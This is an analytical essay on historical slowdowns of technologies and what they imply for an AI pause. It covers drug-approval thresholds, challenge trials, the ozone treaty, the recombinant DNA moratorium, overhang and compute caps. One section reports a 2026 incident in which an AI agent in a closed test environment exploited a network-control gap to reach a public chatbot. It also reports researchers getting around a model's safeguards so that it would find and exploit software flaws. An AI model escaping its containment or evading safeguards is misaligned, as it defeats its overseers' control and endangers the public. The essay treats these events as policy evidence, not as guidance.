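Chance can make a useless drug look effective in a trial, or an effective drug look useless. Regulators usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug, whatever disease it is for. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what that chance should be for each disease to do the least harm.

An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows how the calculation works. It first gives each disease a severity between 0 and 1:

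severity = (D + YLD) / (D + N)

Here D is the number of people who die of the disease in a year, N is the number who have it, and YLD is the years lived with disability, calculated with the same weights as the DALY. The severity is the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works, and it is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the same formula to estimate the harm of approving an ineffective drug with side effects at 0.07 per patient.

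They assume that, before the trial begins, a drug is as likely to work as not. The best rule then depends on the ratio of the two costs. For pancreatic cancer, the ratio is 0.07 / 0.71, or about 0.1, so the regulator should approve the drug unless the results are at least ten times as likely to come from a useless drug as from a good one. For prostate cancer, the ratio is 1.4, so the regulator should approve the drug only if the results are at least 1.4 times as likely to come from a good drug as from a useless one.

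| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The trials for severe diseases are smaller because every extra volunteer delays the drug for everyone else. The 2019 paper gives similar thresholds, 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. In the earlier version, the standard 2.5% threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases and too lenient for the other five.

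Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from the usual rule and find that a standard trial with a 90% chance of detecting a good drug would be the best design only for a disease with a severity of about 0.02. The rule therefore treats approving a useless drug as about three times as bad as rejecting a good one, which makes little sense for a patient with pancreatic cancer.

The exact thresholds depend on generous assumptions. If fewer than half of the drugs entering these trials work, regulators should be stricter. The model also gives every drug the same average side effects, so it leaves out the small chance of another thalidomide or Vioxx, which is the kind of risk that matters most in the dispute over AI.

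The FDA has not adopted this approach as its normal rule. It has issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The commentary *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses some disappointment that the first design method in the guidance still starts from a fixed chance of approving a useless drug.

### Challenge trials in the COVID-19 pandemic

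In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see how many catch the disease in daily life. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of volunteers. So many of the unvaccinated volunteers fall ill that a difference between them and the vaccinated volunteers shows up quickly. The Actuary's *Human Challenge Studies* says fewer than 100 volunteers would have been enough for a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with more than 40,000 in Pfizer's trial, and suggests the method could have saved over three months.

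Nobody ran a challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines on other evidence. AI Impacts estimates that the lack of earlier trials led to between 100,000 and 1 million additional deaths and cost $1–10 trillion. It attributes this lack to ethical norms enforced by institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. These boards became a legal requirement for much American research after 1974.

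The main objection is that a quicker test would not have brought vaccination forward by the same amount. Researchers first had to prepare a suitable strain of the virus and a secure place to infect people. A trial of 100 healthy young volunteers also provides little evidence about rare side effects or protection in old people, so regulators would probably have wanted a large trial as well. Factories could also make only a limited number of doses in the first months.

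Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020) simulated several kinds of trial under 504 combinations of assumptions. A challenge trial did best only if researchers could set it up quickly or the virus was spreading slowly. In those cases it prevented about 8,000 more American deaths than the next best design. The United States had roughly a fifth of the world's recorded COVID-19 deaths at the time, so the same advantage worldwide would prevent about 40,000 deaths, less than half of AI Impacts' lower figure. The trials that companies actually ran may have been slower than the next best design, in which case the real loss was larger.

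There was also limited time to save. Pfizer and BioNTech took 326 days to deliver their vaccine, and Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* cites an estimate that the fastest possible time was 250–300 days, or four to eleven weeks less. Even a few weeks could matter a great deal, since Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented up to 20 million deaths in their first year. It is therefore plausible that a faster vaccine would have saved 100,000 lives, but saving a million would have required supplying vaccines much earlier around the world, not just approving them earlier.

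### Why replacing ozone-depleting chemicals was cheap

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer and cataracts, and some damage to crops and sea life. British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required them to stop almost all production by 1996 and gave poorer countries until 2010.

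A 1997 study for the Canadian environment ministry estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost $235 billion worldwide between 1987 and 2060. It put the benefits from reduced damage to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, about twice the cost. The study also estimated that the treaty would prevent about 333,500 deaths from skin cancer and 129 million cases of cataracts, which it did not convert into money.

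The US Environmental Protection Agency did put a value on health, and its 1988 estimates were far more favourable. The agency expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over many decades. These totals depend heavily on the discount rate and the value placed on a life, but the costs were so small that the treaty would be worthwhile even if either changed greatly. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits, so it had good reason to act even if other countries refused. Few people believe a country would have similar reason to pause frontier AI alone.

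The costs were low because manufacturers found ways to keep food cold and make spray cans work without CFCs. Many spray cans could use hydrocarbon gases, which were cheaper than CFCs. Electronics companies had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and some switched to soap and water or changed their process so that the boards no longer needed cleaning. Refrigerators needed new chemicals, which DuPont and other producers had begun to study in the 1970s and developed seriously once they expected regulation.

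The treaty also allowed several years for the change and made exceptions where no good substitute existed yet, as with asthma inhalers. As companies learned more, the expected cost fell. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency expected a 50% cut to cost $3.55 per kilogram of CFCs, but by 1993 it expected a complete phase-out to cost $2.45.

Hydrofluorocarbons replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. They do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too. Still, with substitutes available, almost nobody had to give up refrigeration. In an AI pause, existing models could do some of what later models would have done, but people would have to go without any cure that only a later model could have found.

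### What ending atmospheric nuclear tests saved

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Their tests had spread radioactive material around the world. According to the United Nations committee on radiation, the average person's yearly dose from this fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about 5% of the dose from natural sources, and had fallen to about 0.005 millisieverts by 2000. France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980, but these tests were a small part of the total.

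In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a campaign group, estimated that all atmospheric nuclear tests would cause 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000 and 2.4 million in the long run. More than 90% of the explosive power came from tests between 1945 and 1962, so each year of testing in that period would cause, on average, about 22,000 deaths by 2000 and about 120,000 eventually. By this rough estimate, each further year of testing at the same pace would have caused as many again.

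Both figures depend on the assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer. Scientists commonly make this assumption but cannot test it directly at such low doses, because the extra cancers would be far too few to detect among ordinary ones. The larger figure also includes deaths over thousands of years from radioactive carbon, which count for almost nothing under any ordinary discount rate. It is also uncertain how much testing would have taken place without the treaty. The nuclear powers might have reduced testing anyway, or continued at the record pace of 1961 and 1962, which was several times the average.

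The treaty did little to slow the development of nuclear weapons. The three governments moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. As with CFCs, the ban was less of a burden because a substitute was available. The ban is good evidence that rivals can agree to stop a harmful practice, but these rivals gave up only one way of testing weapons and kept developing them.

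### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Individual cases cannot show how often caution is a mistake, especially if people remember some kinds of error better than others. One chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) addresses this question. Most of the report describes harms that governments ignored for too long, such as lead in petrol, but in this chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner look for cases where governments acted on a risk that turned out not to be real.

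Hansen and Tickner (2013) collected 88 cases that other writers had described as excessive caution. They counted a case as a false alarm if a government had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk was not real. Only four of the 88 met both conditions.

| Classification | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows that the danger existed | Damage to the ozone layer |
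| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Genetically modified organisms |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People worried but no government acted | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one danger and overlooked others | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
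| False alarm | 4 | A government acted and the danger was not real | Saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms were not slowdowns. In 1971 the US government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return. In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because some of them had developed a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal. Caution about the flu had led the government to introduce the vaccine too quickly.

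The other two restricted a product. The United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener, after it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not cause the disease in people. The FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills bacteria with radiation, from the late 1960s until the 1980s. Hansen and Tickner cite an estimate that irradiating 10% of American poultry would have saved up to $50 million a year. They think the delay did little harm because a substitute, cleaner food processing, could prevent many of the same infections.

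Critics have accused the agency of choosing cases that favour precaution. The criticism is fair for the rest of *Late lessons*, for which the editors chose mainly warnings that governments had ignored, but not for the 88 cases, most of which Hansen and Tickner took from a few authors who think regulators are too cautious.

The classification is easier to criticise. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a response to the original version of the study, Cox (2007) argued that the study labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, it counted some statistical links with disease as proven causes and treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, makes a similar complaint on Cambridge Network about modified crops. It also objects to the agency's treatment of the MMR vaccine, but wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner treated the vaccine's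 safety as unresolved.

The 32 undecided cases matter most because they could raise the number of false alarms from four to 36, if all of them turned out to be harmless and governments had restricted every one. Hansen and Tickner call something a false alarm only when there is strong evidence that it is safe, and that evidence can take decades to collect. The true number is probably well between four and 36. The evidence that modified food is safe has grown stronger since 2013, for instance, but other suspected risks may yet prove real.

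Their treatment of nuclear power is also hard to defend. They argue that halting American construction was not excessive, because critics had ignored radioactive waste and the high cost of nuclear electricity. But an expensive power station is mainly a problem for its owners and customers, and they do not compare either problem with the deaths from burning coal. Their definition would not count a case as a false alarm if the danger was real, even if the government's response did more harm than good.

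The requirement for government action excludes other costly mistakes, such as the MMR scare, which led British parents to vaccinate fewer children even though health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. It also excludes voluntary halts, such as the biologists' 1974 moratorium on gene splicing.

Even if all 88 cases were classified correctly, they would not show how often precaution fails, because they include only restrictions that someone complained about. Nobody knows how many other restrictions drew no complaint because they worked, or because the people who lost a benefit never knew about it. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European laws and court decisions and found that officials did not apply precaution consistently. The record of one set of restrictions is therefore a weak guide to how well the next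 one will work.

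## Whether pauses end, and what follows when they do

Many pauses have lasted far longer than planned, which increases the benefits lost. If the loss is the same each year, a pause planned for six months that lasts six years causes twelve times the expected loss. An estimate of an AI pause's cost therefore depends on a forecast of when it would end.

The researcher Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divides moratoria into brief ones, such as the 1974 halt to gene-splicing experiments, and those that turn into indefinite bans, such as the bans on cloning people and editing human embryos. Barnett gives a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. That range is a personal judgement, not a frequency from past cases.

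Some halts fit neither group. Matthew Barnett treats the 1958 halt to nuclear tests as a moratorium that became permanent, but it ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The 1963 treaty came only after two more years of very heavy testing.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues showed that bacteria would copy a foreign gene spliced into a small ring of bacterial DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that escaped bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg shelved the experiment.

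The US National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The halt would last until scientists understood the dangers better or could stop the organisms from spreading. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting.

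The Academy's letter on recombinant DNA had no legal force and left much gene splicing unrestricted, but researchers appear to have complied with it. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* incorrectly describes it as a ban on all recombinant DNA experiments.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with stronger physical barriers for experiments estimated to be riskier and with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs. In June 1976, 23 months after the letter, NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which formally ended the moratorium for the scientists it funded.

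In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own halt, asking Harvard and MIT to stop the riskier experiments for three months. It later extended the halt. A review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, heard evidence from both sides and recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. The council agreed in February 1977, seven months after the halt began.

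The moratorium probably did little harm, because it delayed early research rather than a finished product. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, reached American patients in 1982, and most people with diabetes could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime. The guidelines may have done more harm than the moratorium. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined the experiment. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and came to regret it, complained that the guidelines held back research on cancer viruses.

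Most of the feared harm turned out not to be real, and nobody has traced an outbreak to the kinds of bacteria that Berg and colleagues worried about. In 1979 American researchers reported that they had tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. The DNA was far less infectious in the bacteria than in the virus itself. NIH had begun to relax its guidelines by then, and within a few years it exempted most experiments from them.

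But the general worry about engineered germs was reasonable. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that adding one mouse gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, had made the virus kill even some vaccinated mice. The moratorium gave biologists time to find out which experiments were dangerous, when waiting did little harm.

### How long other halts lasted

Few of the halts in this table ended on schedule.

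| Halt | Planned length, or condition for ending it | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year | Almost three years, then collapse |
| Some gene-splicing experiments, 1974 | Better knowledge of the risks, or ways to contain them | 23 months |
| Riskier gene splicing in Cambridge, 1976 | Three months | Seven months |
| New US reactors, 1979 | None | 33 years |
| New EU approvals of modified crops, 1998 | New rules on labelling and tracing | Five and a half years |
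| Eight German reactors, 2011 | Three months | Permanent |
| Japan's reactors, 2011–2012 | New safety standards | Four years for the first lasting restart; most remain shut |
| Bird flu transmission experiments, 2012 | 60 days | One year |
| US funding of some virus research, 2014 | A new federal policy | Three years and two months |
| Editing embryos to start a pregnancy, 2015 | Proof of safety and broad public agreement | 11 years so far |

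The two halts to virus research concerned "gain of function" experiments, which give a germ new abilities. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days while governments discussed it, but they did not resume until a year later. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health let ten of them continue.

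The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a system for reviewing each risky proposal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again. He gave officials 120 days to write a stricter policy, and they missed the deadline.

In Europe, regulators approved no new genetically modified crops between October 1998 and May 2004. Several governments said in 1999 that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the crops and tracing them through the food supply. Those rules came into force in 2004 and approvals resumed, but mainly for imports, so the halt largely continued for European farmers who wanted to plant the crops.

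A formal halt accounted for only a small part of the long gap in American reactor building after Three Mile Island. By 1980 regulators were again letting companies start up plants that were already built, but companies did not resume applying to build new ones until 2007.

### What the halts that ended had in common

Officials could meet the conditions for ending three of the pauses by writing a document: NIH guidelines for the gene-splicing moratorium, a health department review policy for the 2014 funding pause, and a labelling law for the EU's halt to approvals. The condition for editing embryos is much harder to meet. An international summit in 2015 said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and there was "broad societal consensus", but nobody has the job of deciding when that consensus exists.

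A precise condition for ending a pause does not help if nobody can satisfy it. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. By 2025 the government had still not done so, and the law remained in force.

An institution must also have the power to lift the halt. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its annual budget to forbid the Food and Drug Administration from even considering applications to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. The ban expires each year unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done every year.

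The same American ban blocks mitochondrial donation, which replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's. Mitochondria are small structures that power the cell and carry a little DNA of their own. The ban also stops the American regulator from looking at evidence on the treatment. Britain once barred the treatment too, but a 2008 law gave ministers a way to permit it later. Britain's fertility regulator convened experts who reviewed the science repeatedly, Parliament approved the treatment in 2015, and the regulator licensed the first clinic in 2017. Doctors reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after the treatment.

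Whether a pause ends also depends on how much people want the work to resume. Molecular biologists wanted to resume their work in 1975, and in their own proposals they showed regulators how they could do so safely. American utilities had little interest in new reactors in the 1980s. Many gene-editing researchers support the halt to embryo editing. In 2019 a group that included Berg asked for a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years, and in 2025 several scientific and industry groups asked for ten years.

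Germany's government turned a three-month nuclear halt into a phase-out even though reactor owners wanted to keep operating. An industry's wishes may count for little when most voters oppose it. These are a handful of cases that people remember, so they suggest what to look for in a proposal but are not a basis for estimating the probability that a pause will end.

Authorities have sometimes held a technology back until it seemed good and then allowed it. NIH and its advisers did this with gene splicing, the Cambridge board with local research, and British authorities with mitochondrial donation. Japan's nuclear regulator has also examined reactors one at a time since 2013, and owners had restarted 14 by the end of 2024. These cases contradict the economist Robin Hanson's general claim that outside forces ended past blockages and that no committee with the power to wait has held back a change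 and later allowed it because it seemed good.

Hanson's claim could still hold for a body with worldwide power over a technology with as many uses as AI, since each of those bodies controlled only one country, city or source of money. Outside pressure also mattered in some cases. For example, the United States, Canada and Argentina filed a trade complaint against the EU a year before it resumed approving genetically modified crops.

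Proposals for pausing AI differ in how the pause would end. Amodei's waiting period would normally expire on a fixed date. The 2025 statement on superintelligence would instead require scientific consensus and public support, which is close to the condition for editing embryos. Matthew Barnett argues that a pause requiring proof of safety might last for decades, because a model could hide its intentions even under close examination. This objection is strong against requiring proof, but weaker against a condition such as passing a specified set of tests. Such tests might miss a dangerous model, so a pause that is easier to end also gives less protection.

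### Overhang

Overhang is unused potential that builds up during a pause and could make progress jump when the pause ends. Suppose governments stop companies from training stronger models for five years, but chips and training methods keep improving. When the pause ends, a company can use all those improvements at once.

Matthew Barnett's figures show the price of computation halving roughly every two to three years, so five years would make chips about four times as cost-effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability about threefold each year, or about 243-fold over five years. Together, the two trends would make the same budget go almost a thousand times further. After a 90-day pause, the combined gain would be only about 1.4 times.

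A sudden jump in AI ability when a pause ends could be more dangerous than steady progress, because safety researchers would have less time to study each new level of ability. Matthew Barnett adds that governments might foresee the jump and keep extending the pause to avoid it. Lifting the pause in stages could reduce both problems, as the graded rules did for gene splicing.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for overhang in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database of 135 other technologies, several hundred graphs in all. Heninger was looking for a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then a burst of growth back to the trend, driven by inputs that had improved during the pause.

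AI Impacts reports no good example of a technology catching up to its old trend after an outside restriction ended. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped advancing in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend. Optical cables did return to their trend after a pause, but a technical difficulty had caused that pause, not an outside restriction. After the United States ended its ban on alcohol in 1933, people drank less than they had before the ban, so consumption gives no sign that better production methods had suddenly made alcohol cheaper.

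This makes a jump after an AI pause less likely than a simple extrapolation implies, but it does not settle the question. Most of the technologies in the database never had a halt imposed from outside, so they could not have shown overhang. The strength of the evidence depends on how many did have such a halt, and the search does not give that number. If there were only five, and none showed a jump, the true rate of jumps could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five cases in a row would show no jump about one time in twenty.

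Heninger's explanations also apply unevenly to AI. One is that temporary bans usually become permanent or leave strict rules behind. This prevents a jump only by keeping the technology restricted, so supporters of a pause cannot rely on it and also promise a short pause. Another is that investors and skilled workers leave a field once a ban makes its future doubtful. This seems less likely for frontier AI now, because companies could keep selling existing models. A third is that a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs. A long AI pause would probably slow the development of new chips, though running existing models would still require many chips.

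AI development may also restart faster than nuclear power. A company that finds a better training method can use it on chips it already owns, whereas a country that resumes its nuclear program has to build each reactor. Gene splicing advanced quickly after 1976, but the technique was only a year old when the moratorium began, so there is no earlier trend to compare that progress with.

If overhang let progress catch up soon after a pause, the benefits of later models would arrive only slightly late. An opponent of a pause who predicts a full jump back to the old trend therefore cannot also count the whole length of the pause as a permanent delay.

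### A pause that limits only computing power

Many proposals limit computing power because inspectors can monitor chips more easily than research. But much of the recent growth in capabilities came from better algorithms for building and training models, according to remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish adds that computing power remains important to AI research, but a limit on it alone would leave companies partly free to improve their algorithms.

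Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed to train a given model to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under that limit in a little over four years. To keep blocking such models, the agreement would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms too.

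AI could shorten that time. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as models do more algorithm research, even if training runs grow little. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule that applied only above that level would not have covered them.

Researchers need computing power to invent better methods, so capping it would slow algorithmic progress somewhat. Peter Barnett tested this on 36 innovations behind two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by estimating how much computation the original experiments took. About half would have been possible with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and colleagues propose letting people gather up to 16 such chips without monitoring.

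That result may understate the effect of a cap, because published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the work of testing a method on large models. The computation needed for innovations has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. But researchers under a cap would learn to use limited computation more efficiently.

Small experiments may also miss the most valuable methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. DeepSeek-V3's developers, for example, did well despite US limits on chip exports, but Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that their most useful innovations worked best at scale. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment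 in computing drives algorithmic progress, so in their model a cap on computing slows algorithmic progress too. That assumption also excludes the case that most worries supporters of a pause, in which AI improves its own software without more chips.

A limit could instead target research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies use at most 15% of their computing power to make models more capable, and that auditors check compliance. It roughly estimates that starting this limit in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

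OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better algorithms and more chips both lower this loss, so the limits would cover both. Companies would cross each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, so each halt would have a condition for ending. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and write code. A company could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without crossing the limit.

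### The AI halts of 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. An AI agent in a closed test environment had found a gap in the network controls and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout the pause.

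OpenAI ended the pause itself, after strengthening the barriers around its models. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and evaluation offline and had its strongest models search for ways out. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the ban on internet access during frontier training continues. As in the gene-splicing moratorium, the people doing the work stopped voluntarily and resumed under stricter containment, but here OpenAI alone decided when the containment was good enough.

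The other halt came from the US government, which on 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, so the company switched both models off for every customer. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software flaws and potentially exploit them.

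The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned to general use by 1 July. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The halt on Mythos 5 therefore continued for most customers after the order was lifted.

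Neither ABC News nor 北京商报 estimates the losses from these halts. OpenAI's halt may have delayed its next model by more than 11 days, because the company abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one. The losses from Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal should be easier to measure, since customers had already begun using the models. Researchers could compare what those customers achieved before, during and after the withdrawal, much as they compared German power generation with and without the closed reactors. The harm avoided would be harder to estimate, because it depends on how many attackers would have found the way around the safeguards and what they would have done with it.

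## The argument that past slowdowns count against an AI pause

Robin Hanson set out the main argument of this kind in 2026 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson does not claim that AI is safe. The argument concerns who has to prove what:

1. Over the last few centuries, people who feared a big change have often managed to block it, at least in some large region and for some time.
2. On average, those regions have done badly as a result.
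3. AI is one more big change.
4. Anyone who wants to block it therefore needs concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually harmful.

Hanson accepts that each big change probably carried a risk of huge losses. He therefore argues that a story in which AI ends in disaster is not enough to justify a pause, because opponents of earlier changes had such stories too, and most of them had welcomed the changes before that. Pointing out that AI is unprecedented is not enough either, since almost every big change was unprecedented in some respect.

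Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 big changes would end in disaster, and that people can tell a frightening story about all 5 of them and about 90 of the 95 harmless ones. Hearing such a story raises the chance of disaster only from 5% to 5.3% (5 out of 95). A concrete reason has to turn up much more often with dangerous changes than with harmless ones. If it turned up with 4 of the 5 dangerous changes and only 5 of the 95 harmless ones, finding it would raise the chance of disaster to 44% (4 out of 9).

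In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson argued that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later. A pause costs far more than research does, so it needs a better justification. But people also know more about the problem now than they did in 2019.

### Whether blocking change has usually gone badly

Hanson's post does not list the cases behind the average. When a reader asked which changes anyone had blocked indefinitely, the reply was nuclear energy. An objection to this example was that the United States has 94 working reactors and China has 63. The response was that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger.

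Nuclear power supports Hanson's claim, at least in Germany and Japan, and so do the restrictions on genetically modified crops in much of Africa. The delay to thalidomide and the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals count against it. The result also depends on how much weight each case gets, and with so few measured cases, one or two of them determine the average. The US government estimated that the ozone treaty was worth $3.6 trillion to the United States alone, which is more than even the most inflated forecast of what restrictions on modified crops could cost. The higher estimates of deaths from the nuclear slowdown would outweigh both, at the usual dollar values for a life.

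The measured cases are also unusual, because researchers can estimate the loss from a ban only if someone elsewhere went ahead and the technology worked. If everyone drops a technology early, researchers have nothing to compare. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected on these grounds that when opponents are right they usually win, so the harmful change never happens and is never recorded.

Suppose inventors propose 100 technologies, of which 80 are good and 20 are harmful. Opponents stop 15 of the harmful ones and 10 of the good ones everywhere. They stop another 2 harmful and 20 good ones in only one region. Researchers can study only the 22 regional cases, and find that opponents were right in 2 of them, or 9%. Across all 47 cases, opponents were right in 17, or 36%.

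The numbers are invented, and even in this example most of the opposition was mistaken. The reader who raised the objection also thinks those who fear AI are probably wrong. It is doubtful that opponents who are right usually win, since lead stayed in petrol for decades and Vioxx was on sale for five years. The record also omits good technologies that everyone dropped, and those losses would have helped Hanson's case. The missing cases make the average less certain, but nobody can tell whether it is too high or too low.

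A different problem is that people forget successful precautions. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet’s Paradox* (2025) describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never happened. Governments helped prevent it by signing the Montreal Protocol. The more people believe a warning and act on it, the less credit it gets afterwards. A list of past scares compiled from memory will therefore count too many warnings as false alarms.

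Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave Canadian members of parliament a simpler answer, according to openparliament.ca. He said that many people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong, but some were right, as with nuclear weapons, which governments treat very differently from the internet. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses all warnings, but it is not an example of a successful block, because governments built nuclear weapons before restricting them.

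### One region or the whole world

Another reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Hanson's evidence comes from regional bans, where other regions kept using the technology and provided an imperfect comparison. A global pause would provide no such comparison for estimating what was lost by waiting.

Some of the harm Hanson has in mind comes from a region banning a technology and falling behind its neighbours, which wouldn't happen in a global pause. But a region that bans a crop can still import the harvest, and can copy its neighbours once they have shown that the crop is safe. In a global pause, everyone would go without whatever the next models could do, and it would be harder to notice if the pause was a mistake. That gives some support to Hanson's fear that a pause would continue after the reasons for it had gone.

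Germany reduced its own risk of a reactor accident by closing its reactors. But if an AI system could cause a catastrophe everywhere, a country that paused alone would lose the benefits and still face nearly all of the danger. The record of regional slowdowns is therefore a reasonable guide to what the United States could expect from pausing alone, but a poor guide to a pause that every country observed.

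### From the average to the worst case

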